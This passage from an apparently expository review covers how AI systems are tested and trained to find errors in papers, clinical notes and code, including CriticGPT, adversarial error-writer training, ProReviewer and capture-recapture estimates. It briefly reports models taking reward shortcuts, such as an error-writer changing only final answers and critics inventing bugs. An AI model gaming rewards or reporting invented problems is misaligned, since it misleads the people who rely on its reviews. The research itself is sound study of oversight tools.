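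The choice of model mattered most. With the plain prompt, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini was about 50 percentage points. The structured prompt helped the weaker models more, and much of its benefit came from naming the kinds of error to look for. With a 471-word prompt that did little else, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, nearly the same as SKEPTHICAL. But the judges rejected 17% and 21% of its flags, respectively, so the rest of SKEPTHICAL seems more useful for avoiding false alarms than for finding more errors.

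Being able to run code didn't help an agent that hadn't been told how to check. With the plain prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts on the astrophysics papers and found fewer errors than a single call to the same model. With the structured prompt, it wrote 21 scripts and beat the single call on numbers and mathematics. It could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did, which is the best argument for requiring retrieval. All this took more time and money. A SKEPTHICAL review of an astrophysics paper cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes, compared with 55 cents and two minutes for an average single call with the structured prompt.

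Blatant errors were usually easier to find than subtle ones. Among the nine or ten systems that found a meaningful number of errors, average recall for citation errors rose from 9% for subtle ones to 24% for blatant ones in astrophysics, and from 22% to 52% in machine learning. Among the general errors, though, reviewers caught more of the "subtle" ones, such as typing mistakes, than of the "clear" ones, such as a method that didn't match the results.

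### Why retrieval helped in only one field

In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL found far more citation errors than any other system, but it had no such lead in machine learning, partly because the errors there were easier to catch from memory. A reader who knew the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors without opening the cited paper, for instance because a sentence credited a famous method to the wrong authors. The same was true of only 4 of the 45 astrophysics errors.

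Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about a quarter of the improvement in the single-call models. They attribute the rest to the models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. That is plausible, but different models planted the errors in the two fields, so the machine-learning errors may also have been easier to detect in ways that this sorting didn't capture.

Even in astrophysics, retrieval can't explain all of SKEPTHICAL's recall. The citation module identified 11 of the 45 planted citation errors, or 24%, no better than the 27% that Claude Code found without opening a cited paper. Other parts of SKEPTHICAL caught another ten. The system combines models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and makes many more calls than a single reviewer, and Litvak found that pooling different systems raises recall by itself. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that they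 can't separate these effects. To do so, they would have to run SKEPTHICAL with retrieval switched off, or give three ordinary reviewers from the same companies an equal budget.

### Smaller pieces and more reviewers

*CLASH* provides better support for Parekh and colleagues' advice to check documents in small batches. Sami and colleagues gave two models a whole policy and asked for every contradiction in it. Recall was above 90%, but precision was below 14%. The same models had F1 scores of 20% to 23% on whole policies and 64% to 81% on selected pairs. The pairs had already been filtered, so their smaller size doesn't explain the entire difference.

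There is no ideal amount of surrounding text. When Sami and colleagues increased the context from one clause on each side to ten, Llama 4 Maverick's precision on the university regulations rose from 38% to 72%, but its recall on the government policies fell from 76% to 62%.

Asking one model several times can reduce false alarms. In the inconsistency test with GPT-4o, a majority vote over several answers lowered the share of sound documents flagged from 40% to 30%, and recall rose slightly. Telling the model to reconsider its answer and keep it only if very confident lowered the share to 14%, but recall fell from 76% to 67%. With this instruction, the weaker Llama 3.2-90B flagged so few documents that its recall dropped from 62% to 27%.

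*MedGuards* uses several copies of a model, called agents, to check clinical notes. Two agents separately decide whether a note contains an error. If they disagree, a third reads the note along with their reasons and confidence scores, then decides. The agents find the faulty sentence in the same way, and another agent corrects it. On the MEDEC texts, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54% to 70% at detecting errors and from 37% to 54% at finding the faulty sentence. Simple voting reached 65% and 47%, so the third agent's review of the arguments seems to help.

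GPT-4o-mini correctly identified the faulty sentence 29% of the time when it had to give the sentence's number, and 54% of the time when it quoted the sentence and a program found the closest match. Much of the apparent benefit of using several agents may therefore come from not having to count sentences.

Adding agents made detection worse in *CLASH*. GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 84% on the government policies when it read each pair once with the surrounding clauses. The best design with search tools for every pair scored 69%, and debates between agents did no better. Sami and colleagues suspect that the tools brought in unrelated text, which the model then used to explain away real conflicts. The agents also had little to add because the evidence already fitted in one prompt.

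The model's strength probably matters too. Detailed instructions for each type of contradiction raised the F1 score of a very small Llama model from 11% to 53% on the same policies, but slightly lowered GPT-5.1's. Zubeldia and colleagues found a similar difference in astrophysics, where the structured prompt added 25 points to Gemini's recall and less than one point to GPT-5.5's. Results for MedGuards, which used models from 2024 and 2025, may therefore overstate how much the same arrangement would help the strongest models of late 2026.

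### Changing the model's architecture

All these methods change a model's prompt, its evidence, its tools or the number of times it runs. A developer could instead change the model's architecture, or how it processes text internally. There is little evidence that this helps, and most of it is indirect.

Two of the studies compared language models with systems of a different design. Akhter and colleagues' second labeller was a graph neural network, which represents posts and pieces of evidence as points and passes information along the links between them. Its F1 score on the small claims was 46%, compared with 57% for Qwen. In *CLASH*, a classifier trained specifically to recognise contradictions between two sentences scored 61% on the government policies, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. But both specialised systems were much smaller than the language models and were trained on far less text,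 so these results don't show that their designs were worse.

Singhal and colleagues' restricted-attention experiment is a better test because they changed the attention in the same small model. The model scored much lower on tasks that required comparisons, which shows that architecture can make an internal check harder, but not that a different design would make one easier than ordinary attention does. To test that, a developer could train two models of the same size on the same text, give only one a new form of attention, and compare their recall and false alarms on documents with planted errors and clean copies.

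## Training models to find errors

The usual way to train a model to find errors is to insert a known error into a sound text and reward the model for naming it. Because the developer knows where the error is, a program can score any number of attempts without an expert reading them.

### A reward for flags

A training example made from the discharge note would contain the eleven lines, a request to list any false ones, and a hidden answer, line 10. A simple reward is

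$$R = h - c f$$

where $h$ is 1 if the model flags line 10 and 0 if it doesn't, $f$ is the number of sound lines it flags, and $c$ is the charge for each of those. If a line has probability $p$ of being the planted one, flagging it changes the expected reward by $p - c(1-p)$. Flagging therefore pays only when $p > c/(1+c)$.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to the milk line, 20% to the transfusion line, and 20% to the other nine lines combined.

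| Charge per false flag | Flagging pays above | Lines worth flagging | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | All eleven | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | Milk | 0.4 |
| 2 | 67% | None | 0 |

Without a penalty for false flags, the model learns to flag everything. A penalty of 2 teaches it to leave the line about milk unflagged, even though it has correctly identified the line as suspicious. The training set also needs copies without errors, or the model will learn that every note contains one.

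Real notes also contain errors that nobody planted. Training penalizes a model for correctly flagging one of these, which discourages it from reporting them. Changing $c$ doesn't solve this problem.

Most of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training makes its better-rewarded answers more likely. In one common version, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward $r_i$ is compared with the group's average $\bar r$ and spread $\sigma$:

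$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

With a penalty of 0.5 for each false flag, flagging only the milk scores 1, flagging the milk and the transfusion scores 0.5, flagging nothing scores 0, and flagging only the transfusion scores −0.5. The average of these four scores is 0.25, so training makes the first two answers more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the example, so the planted errors have to be ones the model catches only some of the time.

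### CriticGPT

OpenAI used planted errors in 2024 to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were asked to check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

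Contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and those predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT. Ranking was easier because the contractors knew where the bug was, and they agreed with each other more often than when they ranked critiques of unaltered code.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote shorter reviews, and they acknowledge that some experts could surely do better. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

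However, the human reviews contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus made the reviews more complete but increased the number of invented problems, much as a smaller penalty would in the formula above. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and they reported fewer invented ones.

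### Training an error-writer against an error-finder

Contractors are expensive, and a fixed set of errors becomes too easy as the model improves. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025) used one small model, Qwen3-4B, as both the writer and the finder of errors in solutions to mathematics problems. The writer produced a wrong solution. The finder explained what was wrong, and a fixed model then tried to correct the solution using that explanation. The finder received a higher reward when the correction succeeded, and the writer received one when it failed. In each round, the finder trained on the most successful of eight wrong solutions.

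Training against an opponent made the writer's errors much harder to correct. Five models, including GPT-4o, failed to correct 56% of its wrong solutions, compared with 27% of those from a writer rewarded only for being wrong in the required format. The writer trained without an opponent often took shortcuts. In 32% of its solutions, it gave correct reasoning and changed only the final answer.

The finder seems to have improved too. GPT-4o corrected 67% of the trained writer's errors when it had the finder's explanations, and 36% when it used its own. But during training the finder received the correct answer, which a reviewer of a real document doesn't have. Zou and colleagues also tested it only on errors from the writer it had trained with, so it may have learned that writer's typical errors.

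### ProReviewer and its log

A model can also get better at finding planted errors without training on any. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to review machine-learning papers while keeping a log. At each step, the model reads a section or looks something up, then records claims, questions and notes. It marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and can change the mark later. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

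The model first learned from worked examples in which a much larger model reconstructed how a careful reader might have arrived at a human review. Reinforcement learning then rewarded valid actions, a complete review, technical detail, criticism tied to specific passages, and an overall score close to the human average.

Fang and colleagues tested it on 115 papers from Dycke and Gurevych's collection, with three faulty versions of each.

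| System | Model | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 19% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained | 17% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 15% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, trained | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 2% |

The comparison with ReviewRL is the most informative, because Fang and colleagues gave it the same base model, training stages and rewards as their own model. The extra ten points therefore probably come from the log and the step-by-step reading. The table includes none of the best commercial models, so it doesn't show that a small model can beat them. There is also no count of false alarms, and a check of the automatic judge suggests that about one in eight of the detections it counted were wrong.

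Fang and colleagues examined 150 of ProReviewer's misses, 50 for each kind of planted error. When a result had been changed, about half the misses occurred because ProReviewer didn't compare a number with the relevant table or figure. Among exaggerated or otherwise altered findings, the hardest cases reversed cause and effect, and both directions sounded plausible.

In 44% of the sampled conclusion errors that ProReviewer missed, it had recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the final review in favour of other complaints, such as missing comparisons. ProReviewer missed 73% of conclusion errors, so if the sample is typical, about 32% of all conclusion errors were in the log but not in the review. Including them would have raised recall on these errors from 27% to almost 60%, though perhaps with more false alarms. The reward may be partly responsible, because it favoured detailed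 reviews but did not penalise omitting a serious problem.

### Why imitating reviews may not teach checking

DeepReview and CycleReviewer learned by imitating reviews, and both found almost no errors. Zubeldia and colleagues tested OpenReviewer-8B, which was fine-tuned on about 79,000 conference reviews, and a 14-billion-parameter detector from PaperAudit-Bench, a project that plants errors in papers. Each found less than 3% of the errors even in machine learning, the field they were built for. The detector's failure suggests that training on planted errors isn't enough by itself.

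Small size can't fully explain these scores, because ProReviewer has the same base model as the versions of DeepReview and CycleReviewer in the table. A more likely explanation is that a finished review contains the reviewer's opinions but not the checking behind them. A model can imitate such a review quite well with complaints that fit almost any paper, such as a request for more experiments. The BMJ trials showed that human reviewers also miss most planted errors, so their reviews contain few examples of errors being caught. But neither study reports how the small models did before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether imitation made them worse or just failed to help.

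Many of the criticisms in reviews are also poor. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho et al., 2026) collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 conference papers, 62% from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 judged that 45% rested on false or uncertain premises. Only 27% were both sound and a real challenge to one of the paper's main claims.

Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on only the good criticisms, then used reinforcement learning with the F1 score as the reward. F1 needs no separate penalty for false flags, because they already lower precision. But it can't reward a model for flagging nothing in a clean document, where there are no errors to find. This hardly matters for these papers, which had about six good criticisms each, but it would matter for a discharge note with no errors.

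On papers from the same conference, the trained model outperformed the frontier models it was compared with. Its scores also improved on code, stories and legal contracts, which it hadn't trained on. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded the main results, so the model may partly have learned GPT-5.4's preferences, although Ryu and colleagues report that the method still worked with a different grader.

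### Rewriting the prompt instead

A program can instead improve the model's prompt, which takes fewer resources than training the model. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* describes this approach on MEDEC, a collection of medical texts. In one short text, a person has high activity of an enzyme involved in making uric acid, and the last sentence gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria instead of gout. If the model labels this text correct, a second model receives the first model's answer, the faulty sentence and its correction, and rewrites the prompt to prevent similar mistakes. The program keeps each version of the prompt that does best on at least one text in a separate validation set, and combines useful parts of different versions.

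The researchers used only the texts based on exam questions for training and kept the hospital notes for testing. Each cell gives the share of texts that the model classified correctly before and after training.

| Model | All texts | Exam texts | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9% / 78.5% | 72.0% / 81.6% | 57.6% / 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.8% / 69.0% | 60.2% / 70.0% | 53.4% / 67.1% |
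| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% / 63.1% | 58.5% / 61.5% | 53.7% / 65.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.3% / 51.4% | 51.1% / 52.1% | 51.8% / 50.0% |

With the new prompt, GPT-5 scored between the two doctors who took the same test. The smallest model's score hardly changed, perhaps because it lacked the medical knowledge to use better instructions.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the original prompt, Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 76% of the correct exam texts. The best prompt for GPT-5 tells the model to "be conservative" and not to treat acceptable differences in practice as errors. It also includes a few medical facts, such as which bacterium usually infects the valves on the right side of the heart. Both models caught slightly fewer errors afterwards, which could outweigh the benefit where a missed error is dangerous.

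A doctor can read and edit such a prompt, unlike a model's parameters. A hospital would have to edit this prompt before using it, because it says that each text contains at most one error.

### Do the skills carry over to real errors?

The main objection to training on planted errors is that a model may learn to recognise signs of planting instead of learning to check claims. Inserted sentences may read differently from their neighbours or, as in Zhang and colleagues' medical texts, always come last. The errors may also all be of a few types. A model that relied on such clues could do well on new planted errors and still miss a doctor's honest mistake.

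To test whether training on planted errors helps a model find natural ones, a developer could train two copies of the same model for equally long, only one of them on planted errors, and compare them on natural errors that other people had found. The developer should also test both copies on sound documents with harmless edits, because a model that had learned to recognise editing would flag those too.

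McAleese and colleagues ran something close to the first comparison. They trained another version of ChatGPT in a similar way to CriticGPT, but on ordinary ChatGPT data. On ChatGPT's own bugs, CriticGPT without the search over candidates had both higher precision and higher recall than this version. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. Training on planted errors therefore did improve detection of natural ones.

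The transfer was incomplete, though. CriticGPT's advantage over ordinary ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because CriticGPT had learned to ignore many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. A contractor had already caught each of the natural bugs, so this test leaves out the errors people miss. In another experiment, critiques from an early model did not significantly help people choose between a correct and an incorrect ChatGPT solution to a hard programming problem.

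McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to test whether planting a bug left a detectable mark. Small classifiers did badly, so the inserted bugs had no obvious mark. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time, so they must have been using more than the clues the classifier had learned.

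The evidence of transfer beyond code is weaker. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them without code, that a contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique rated the answer substantially lower than the first had. Without critiques, second contractors did so for only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and its critiques may have influenced the second contractors.

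The later studies provide less evidence about this kind of transfer. The optimised medical prompts worked on unfamiliar hospital notes, but people had planted the errors in those notes too. ProReviewer and PaperCritic were trained without planted errors, so they can't have learned the marks of planted errors.

Developers can also build the training data so that a model can't tell from the wording alone whether a sentence is false. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, used genuine sentences from X-ray reports, such as "No pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the lungs. They paired each patient's X-ray with one from another imaging study that differed only in that finding, according to labels extracted from the reports, so the same sentence was true of one image and false of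 the other. The model filled in a checklist from each image without seeing the sentence, and a second model used the checklist to judge whether the sentence was true.

A simple rule compared the checklist with the sentence. On new patients, it accepted true sentences 3 percentage points more often than false ones before training, and 16 points more often afterwards. A medical model that wasn't used in the training measured a similar gain, but the researchers couldn't rule out an unacceptable rise in its false alarms. The model that had supplied the reward measured only about half as much improvement. Much of the disagreement between the two models came from how they treated findings that the checklist didn't mention.

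A hospital could apply the same idea by pairing a sentence from a discharge note with the charts of two patients, only one of whom the sentence describes. The hospital could test the trained model on natural errors that doctors had later corrected in its records, although these would again leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

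## Measuring detection and false alarms

A hospital choosing a checker needs to know how many falsehoods the checker will catch and how many correct claims it will wrongly flag for doctors to reread. Test scores predict the second number poorly because most tests contain far more errors than real documents do.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a note contains 200 claims, one of them false, and a checker has 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. On average, the checker raises 0.8 true flags and about 4 false ones (199 × 0.02), so its precision is about 17% (0.8 / 4.8).

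In general, if a share $\pi$ of the claims is false, a checker with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ has a precision of

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Solving for $f$ gives the false-positive rate that a given precision requires:

$$f = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times r \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

For half the flags on this note to be correct, $f$ has to be 0.8/199, or about 0.4%. This means the checker can wrongly flag about one sound claim in 250, instead of one in 50.

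Most notes contain no planted falsehood. If one note in 1,000 does, the checker reads 200,000 claims for each falsehood and raises about 4,000 false flags and 0.8 true ones. A doctor who spent a minute on each flag would work for 67 hours, and there would still be a one in five chance that the checker had not flagged the false line. Raising precision to 50% would require a false-positive rate of about four in a million.

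| Claims the checker reads | Share that are false | False flags per true flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test in which half the claims are false | 50% | 0.025 | 98% |
| One note of 200 claims with one falsehood | 0.5% | 5 | 17% |
| 1,000 such notes with one falsehood among them | 0.0005% | 5,000 | 0.02% |

The checker is the same in every row, so a precision figure means little unless the test's share of errors is also reported. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better to documents with a different share of errors, but not perfectly. People raise their threshold for flagging when errors are rare, and a model may flag more if it is prompted to expect errors.

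A hospital could have a second checker reread only the flagged claims. If the second checker had the same error rates as the first and erred independently, a note with one falsehood would average 0.64 true flags and 0.08 false ones, a precision of 89%. The 1,000 notes would still have about 80 false flags in total. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an unusual but correct dose could easily mislead both checkers.

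Some of the 4,000 flags would be correct because they would catch natural errors, which can be fairly common. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers had pointed out at least one inconsistency involving the text, figures, tables or equations in 17% of the submissions it analyzed from a large machine-learning conference. A checker that looks for mistakes of every kind therefore wastes less of its readers' time than one meant only for deliberate falsehoods.

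### What a sound test needs

A checker that wrongly flags 2% of true claims has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of raising at least one false alarm in a note of 200 true claims, if the flags are independent. If it were scored only on whether it reported an error somewhere in each note, it would be marked correct on nearly every faulty note of that length, even when it missed the false claim. Testing it on error-free copies would reveal the problem, as would requiring it to locate the error.

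The errors should also vary in severity. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 found all of the blatant numerical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers and 42% of the subtle ones. A test with only one severity level would have made the model look either mediocre or perfect. Severity levels are comparable only within one type of error.

Ideally, each document contains one planted error, because a reviewer who has found a serious flaw may stop looking. Most copies in Zubeldia and colleagues' test had four. To check whether blatant errors distracted reviewers from others, they compared detection rates by the most severe other error in the same copy. Reviewers found 47% of errors when that other error was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, which is no measurable effect. But every error shared its copy with at least one other, so this comparison can't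 show whether the presence of other errors affects detection. Testing that would have required 12 faulty copies of each paper instead of three, and doing so for five papers would have cost about as much as the whole astrophysics test.

A model might also recognise planted text by its style. Selch and colleagues found a similar problem in a multiple-choice test that asked models to pick the correct description of a paper's inconsistency from four options. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewriting the options in a uniform structured format reduced this to 34%, so some clues remained. An equivalent control for a planted contradiction would show a model the altered sentence and its neighbours, but not the passage it contradicts. If the model still picks out the altered sentence more often than chance, it is using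 clues other than the contradiction.

Someone then has to judge the flags that match no planted error, since some will be genuine errors in the original. This is harder than scoring recall. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, three models judged whether a review mentioned a planted error, and the correlation between any two judges' verdicts was at least 0.9. When they judged whether a general criticism of a clean copy was valid, the correlation was only 0.32 to 0.58. Published false-alarm figures are therefore less reliable than recall figures. Judging also accounts for much of the cost. Judging the reviews cost $167, compared with 87 cents for planting the astrophysics errors.

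*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured precision and recall on separate material. For precision, people checked 316 flags that an AI checker had raised in 60 published papers. For recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of other papers. This division is sensible because unaltered papers produce the kind of false alarms a user would see, and planting errors gives a known total against which to measure recall. Litvak used only planted errors and acknowledges that his test can measure recall but not precision.

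Finally, the documents should be newer than the models, as Zubeldia and colleagues' papers were. A model trained on the genuine version might detect an altered number because it memorized the original, which would not help with a new document. Xi and colleagues extended FLAWS with 115 altered papers from outside machine learning and warn that the models may have been trained on the originals, though no model found more than half of the errors. Any fixed set of documents eventually has this problem, as developers train new models on later text.

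### Estimating how many errors remain

Outside a test, nobody knows how many errors a document contains. Error seeding estimates the total by adding known ones. Suppose an editor plants 10 errors in a long report, and a reviewer finds 7 of them along with 14 errors that were already there. If the reviewer's recall is 70% for both kinds, the report originally had 14/0.7 = 20 errors, and six of them are still undetected.

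Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method for computer programs in 1972. Ten planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. Finding 7 of 10 is compatible with a true recall between about 35% and 93%, which puts the number of natural errors between 15 and 40.

The method also assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as natural ones. Suppose five of the planted errors were wrong numbers, all of which the reviewer found, and five were omissions, of which the reviewer found two. The total is still 7 out of 10. If the 14 natural errors the reviewer found were 12 wrong numbers and two omissions, estimating each type separately gives 12 + 2/0.4 = 17 natural errors. If they were four wrong numbers and ten omissions, the estimate is 4 + 10/0.4 = 29. Later versions of error seeding estimate each type separately. Litvak would like to weight his results by how often each kind of error occurs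 in real papers, but those frequencies are unknown.

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists developed it to count fish and birds, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. For a document, two reviewers, A and B, read the same text separately. Suppose A finds 12 errors, B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found half of A's errors, so B's 10 are presumably half of the total:

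$$N = \frac{N_A \times N_B}{N_{AB}} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

A and B have found 16 different errors between them, which leaves four. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a better estimate of the number missed for small samples:

$$X = \frac{(N_A - N_{AB} + 1)(N_B - N_{AB} + 1)}{N_{AB}} = \frac{7 \times 5}{6} \approx 5.8$$

Their formula for the standard deviation gives about 5.3 here, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from almost no errors to more than ten. The calculation also requires a record of which errors each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops other methods for cases where each inspector recorded only a total.

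### Shared blind spots and false flags

Capture-recapture assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If the document also contained ten omissions that neither A nor B could see, their lists and the estimate of 20 would stay the same, but the true number would be 30. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst in this case, because both reviewers seem to have found nearly everything.

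Software inspectors have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate the total number of defects, often without knowing the true number. Planted errors make it possible to check the estimate. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, SKEPTHICAL found about 125 of the 177 planted errors and Claude Code with the structured prompt found 108. The published correlation between their results, 0.27, implies that both systems found about 87 of the same errors. Capture-recapture would estimate the total as 125 × 108/87, or about 155. Together the two systems found 146, so a user would think nine errors remained when the true number was 31.

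Much of this shortfall may come from mixing easy and hard types of error. Both systems did far better on numbers than on citations, which increases their overlap even if they work independently. For citation errors alone, the correlation was about 0.04. SKEPTHICAL found 21 of these errors and Claude Code found 12, with about six in common, which gives an estimated total of 42, close to the true number of 45. Separate estimates for each type help here too, but they can't reveal a type of error that every reviewer misses, such as the seven omissions that no system caught in Litvak's test.

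False flags raise the estimate instead. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how mistakes in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that biologists never catch again, which makes a population look too large. If A and B each added four false flags of their own to their lists, the estimate would rise from 20 to 16 × 14/6, or about 37. Someone therefore has to confirm every flag before doing the calculation. Otherwise, false flags and shared blind spots could cancel out and produce a believable total by accident.

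### Natural errors and the SPOT collection

Tests on natural errors don't have to assume that planted ones are typical. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. They found the errors through withdrawal notices and PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published research, and kept only those that the original authors had admitted and that a reader could see within the paper.

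Ten models received each paper with its figures and had to list the errors and their locations. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, compared with 10.1% and 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from spring 2025, and both measures need interpretation.

Precision was bound to be low, because Son and colleagues counted every flag outside the 91 listed errors as false. Most papers had only one listed error, so a model that found every listed error but raised five flags per paper would have had a precision of 22%. To justify the rule, experts examined the flags that o3 and Gemini had raised on two papers. They found one genuine unlisted error, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Two papers are too few to justify the rule, especially since many of GPT-5's extra flags in Kensho's test on long reports were genuine errors.

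The recall figure combines very different tasks. Of the 91 errors, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, and o3 found none of these even in four attempts. Its recall was about 35% on 48 errors that a reader could find from the text alone. The results also varied between attempts. On average, o3 found 18% of all the errors in one attempt, and it found 38% across four attempts combined.

Newer models do much better on part of SPOT. In June 2026, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues reported results on 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers, in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors in a single call, while Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7%. The tool divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones and combines the reports on each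 segment. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about maps between mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample.

Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside the original 21.1%. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the older figure includes the image errors and was graded more strictly, as they acknowledge. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 63% of the errors within four attempts. The newer model may also have seen the withdrawal notices in training, since the papers date from 2024 onwards and some notices explain what was wrong.

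The paper does not report precision on SPOT. An earlier version of the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to two conferences, and authors who answered a survey were mostly enthusiastic. However, only 56% of respondents at one conference and 65% at the other considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Nobody appears to have published scores on all of SPOT for models from late 2026.

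Selch and colleagues' collection also consists of natural errors, 384 inconsistencies that reviewers noticed in 353 papers. The 21 models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 27.8% and 53.9% on multiple-choice questions about these inconsistencies, where guessing would give 25%. The questions stated that an inconsistency existed, so finding it unprompted would presumably have been harder.

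Natural errors look harder to find than planted ones, as they were in Kensho's test, but collections of natural errors are selective too. An error in a published paper has already got past its authors and usually its reviewers, so it is harder to find than average. But somebody later noticed it, so the collection leaves out errors that nobody has found. SPOT measures how well a model finds serious honest mistakes of this kind. Neither SPOT nor most planted-error tests measure how well the model would find a falsehood chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

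### Planting errors in live work

A hospital could also plant known errors among the notes that its staff or software review every day. This would measure recall under real conditions, including fatigue and time pressure. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need about 60 planted errors per reviewer.

Airport X-ray systems similarly project images of guns or bombs onto scans of real bags and record how often each security officer notices. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images from an airport where the average hit rate was 88%. They judged that 34% contained a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed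 an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers could catch some of these by recognising the fake, so the hit rate may overstate how many real weapons they would find. A planted sentence that clashed with a doctor's usual style would cause the same problem.

Planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, and showing the students where it was after each response, raised the share of the other targets they found. False alarms were rare to begin with and did not increase, whereas they did in the earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more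 common, not from the feedback.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. Students who had to look for both T and O got no better at finding one letter when the added displays contained only the other. Eye tracking in a similar experiment showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the more frequent planted target and did not inspect more of the display. Nobody has tested this with documents, but if reading works the same way, a hospital that planted only wrong doses might make its doctors better at noticing wrong doses without making them better at noticing a missing warning.

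Planting errors in live notes is also more dangerous than projecting a gun onto a scan. The gun is never in the bag, and the system notifies the officer about it immediately. A false dose in a note can reach a pharmacist or patient, and a colleague may copy it into another record. The hospital should plant errors only in a separate copy, keep that copy out of the patient's chart, and log the exact wording and position of each error. Before releasing the note, it should restore the original, add the reviewer's genuine corrections, and use a program to confirm that nothing else differs. It should do this even when the reviewer reports fixing the planted error, because the correction may be wrong.

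Simulation avoids the risk to patients. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff entered a mock treatment room where hazards had been planted in the preparation of a drug. They found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but only 55% noticed the documented allergy. A simulation can't show how well the same people would do during a busy shift, because they know they are there to find mistakes.
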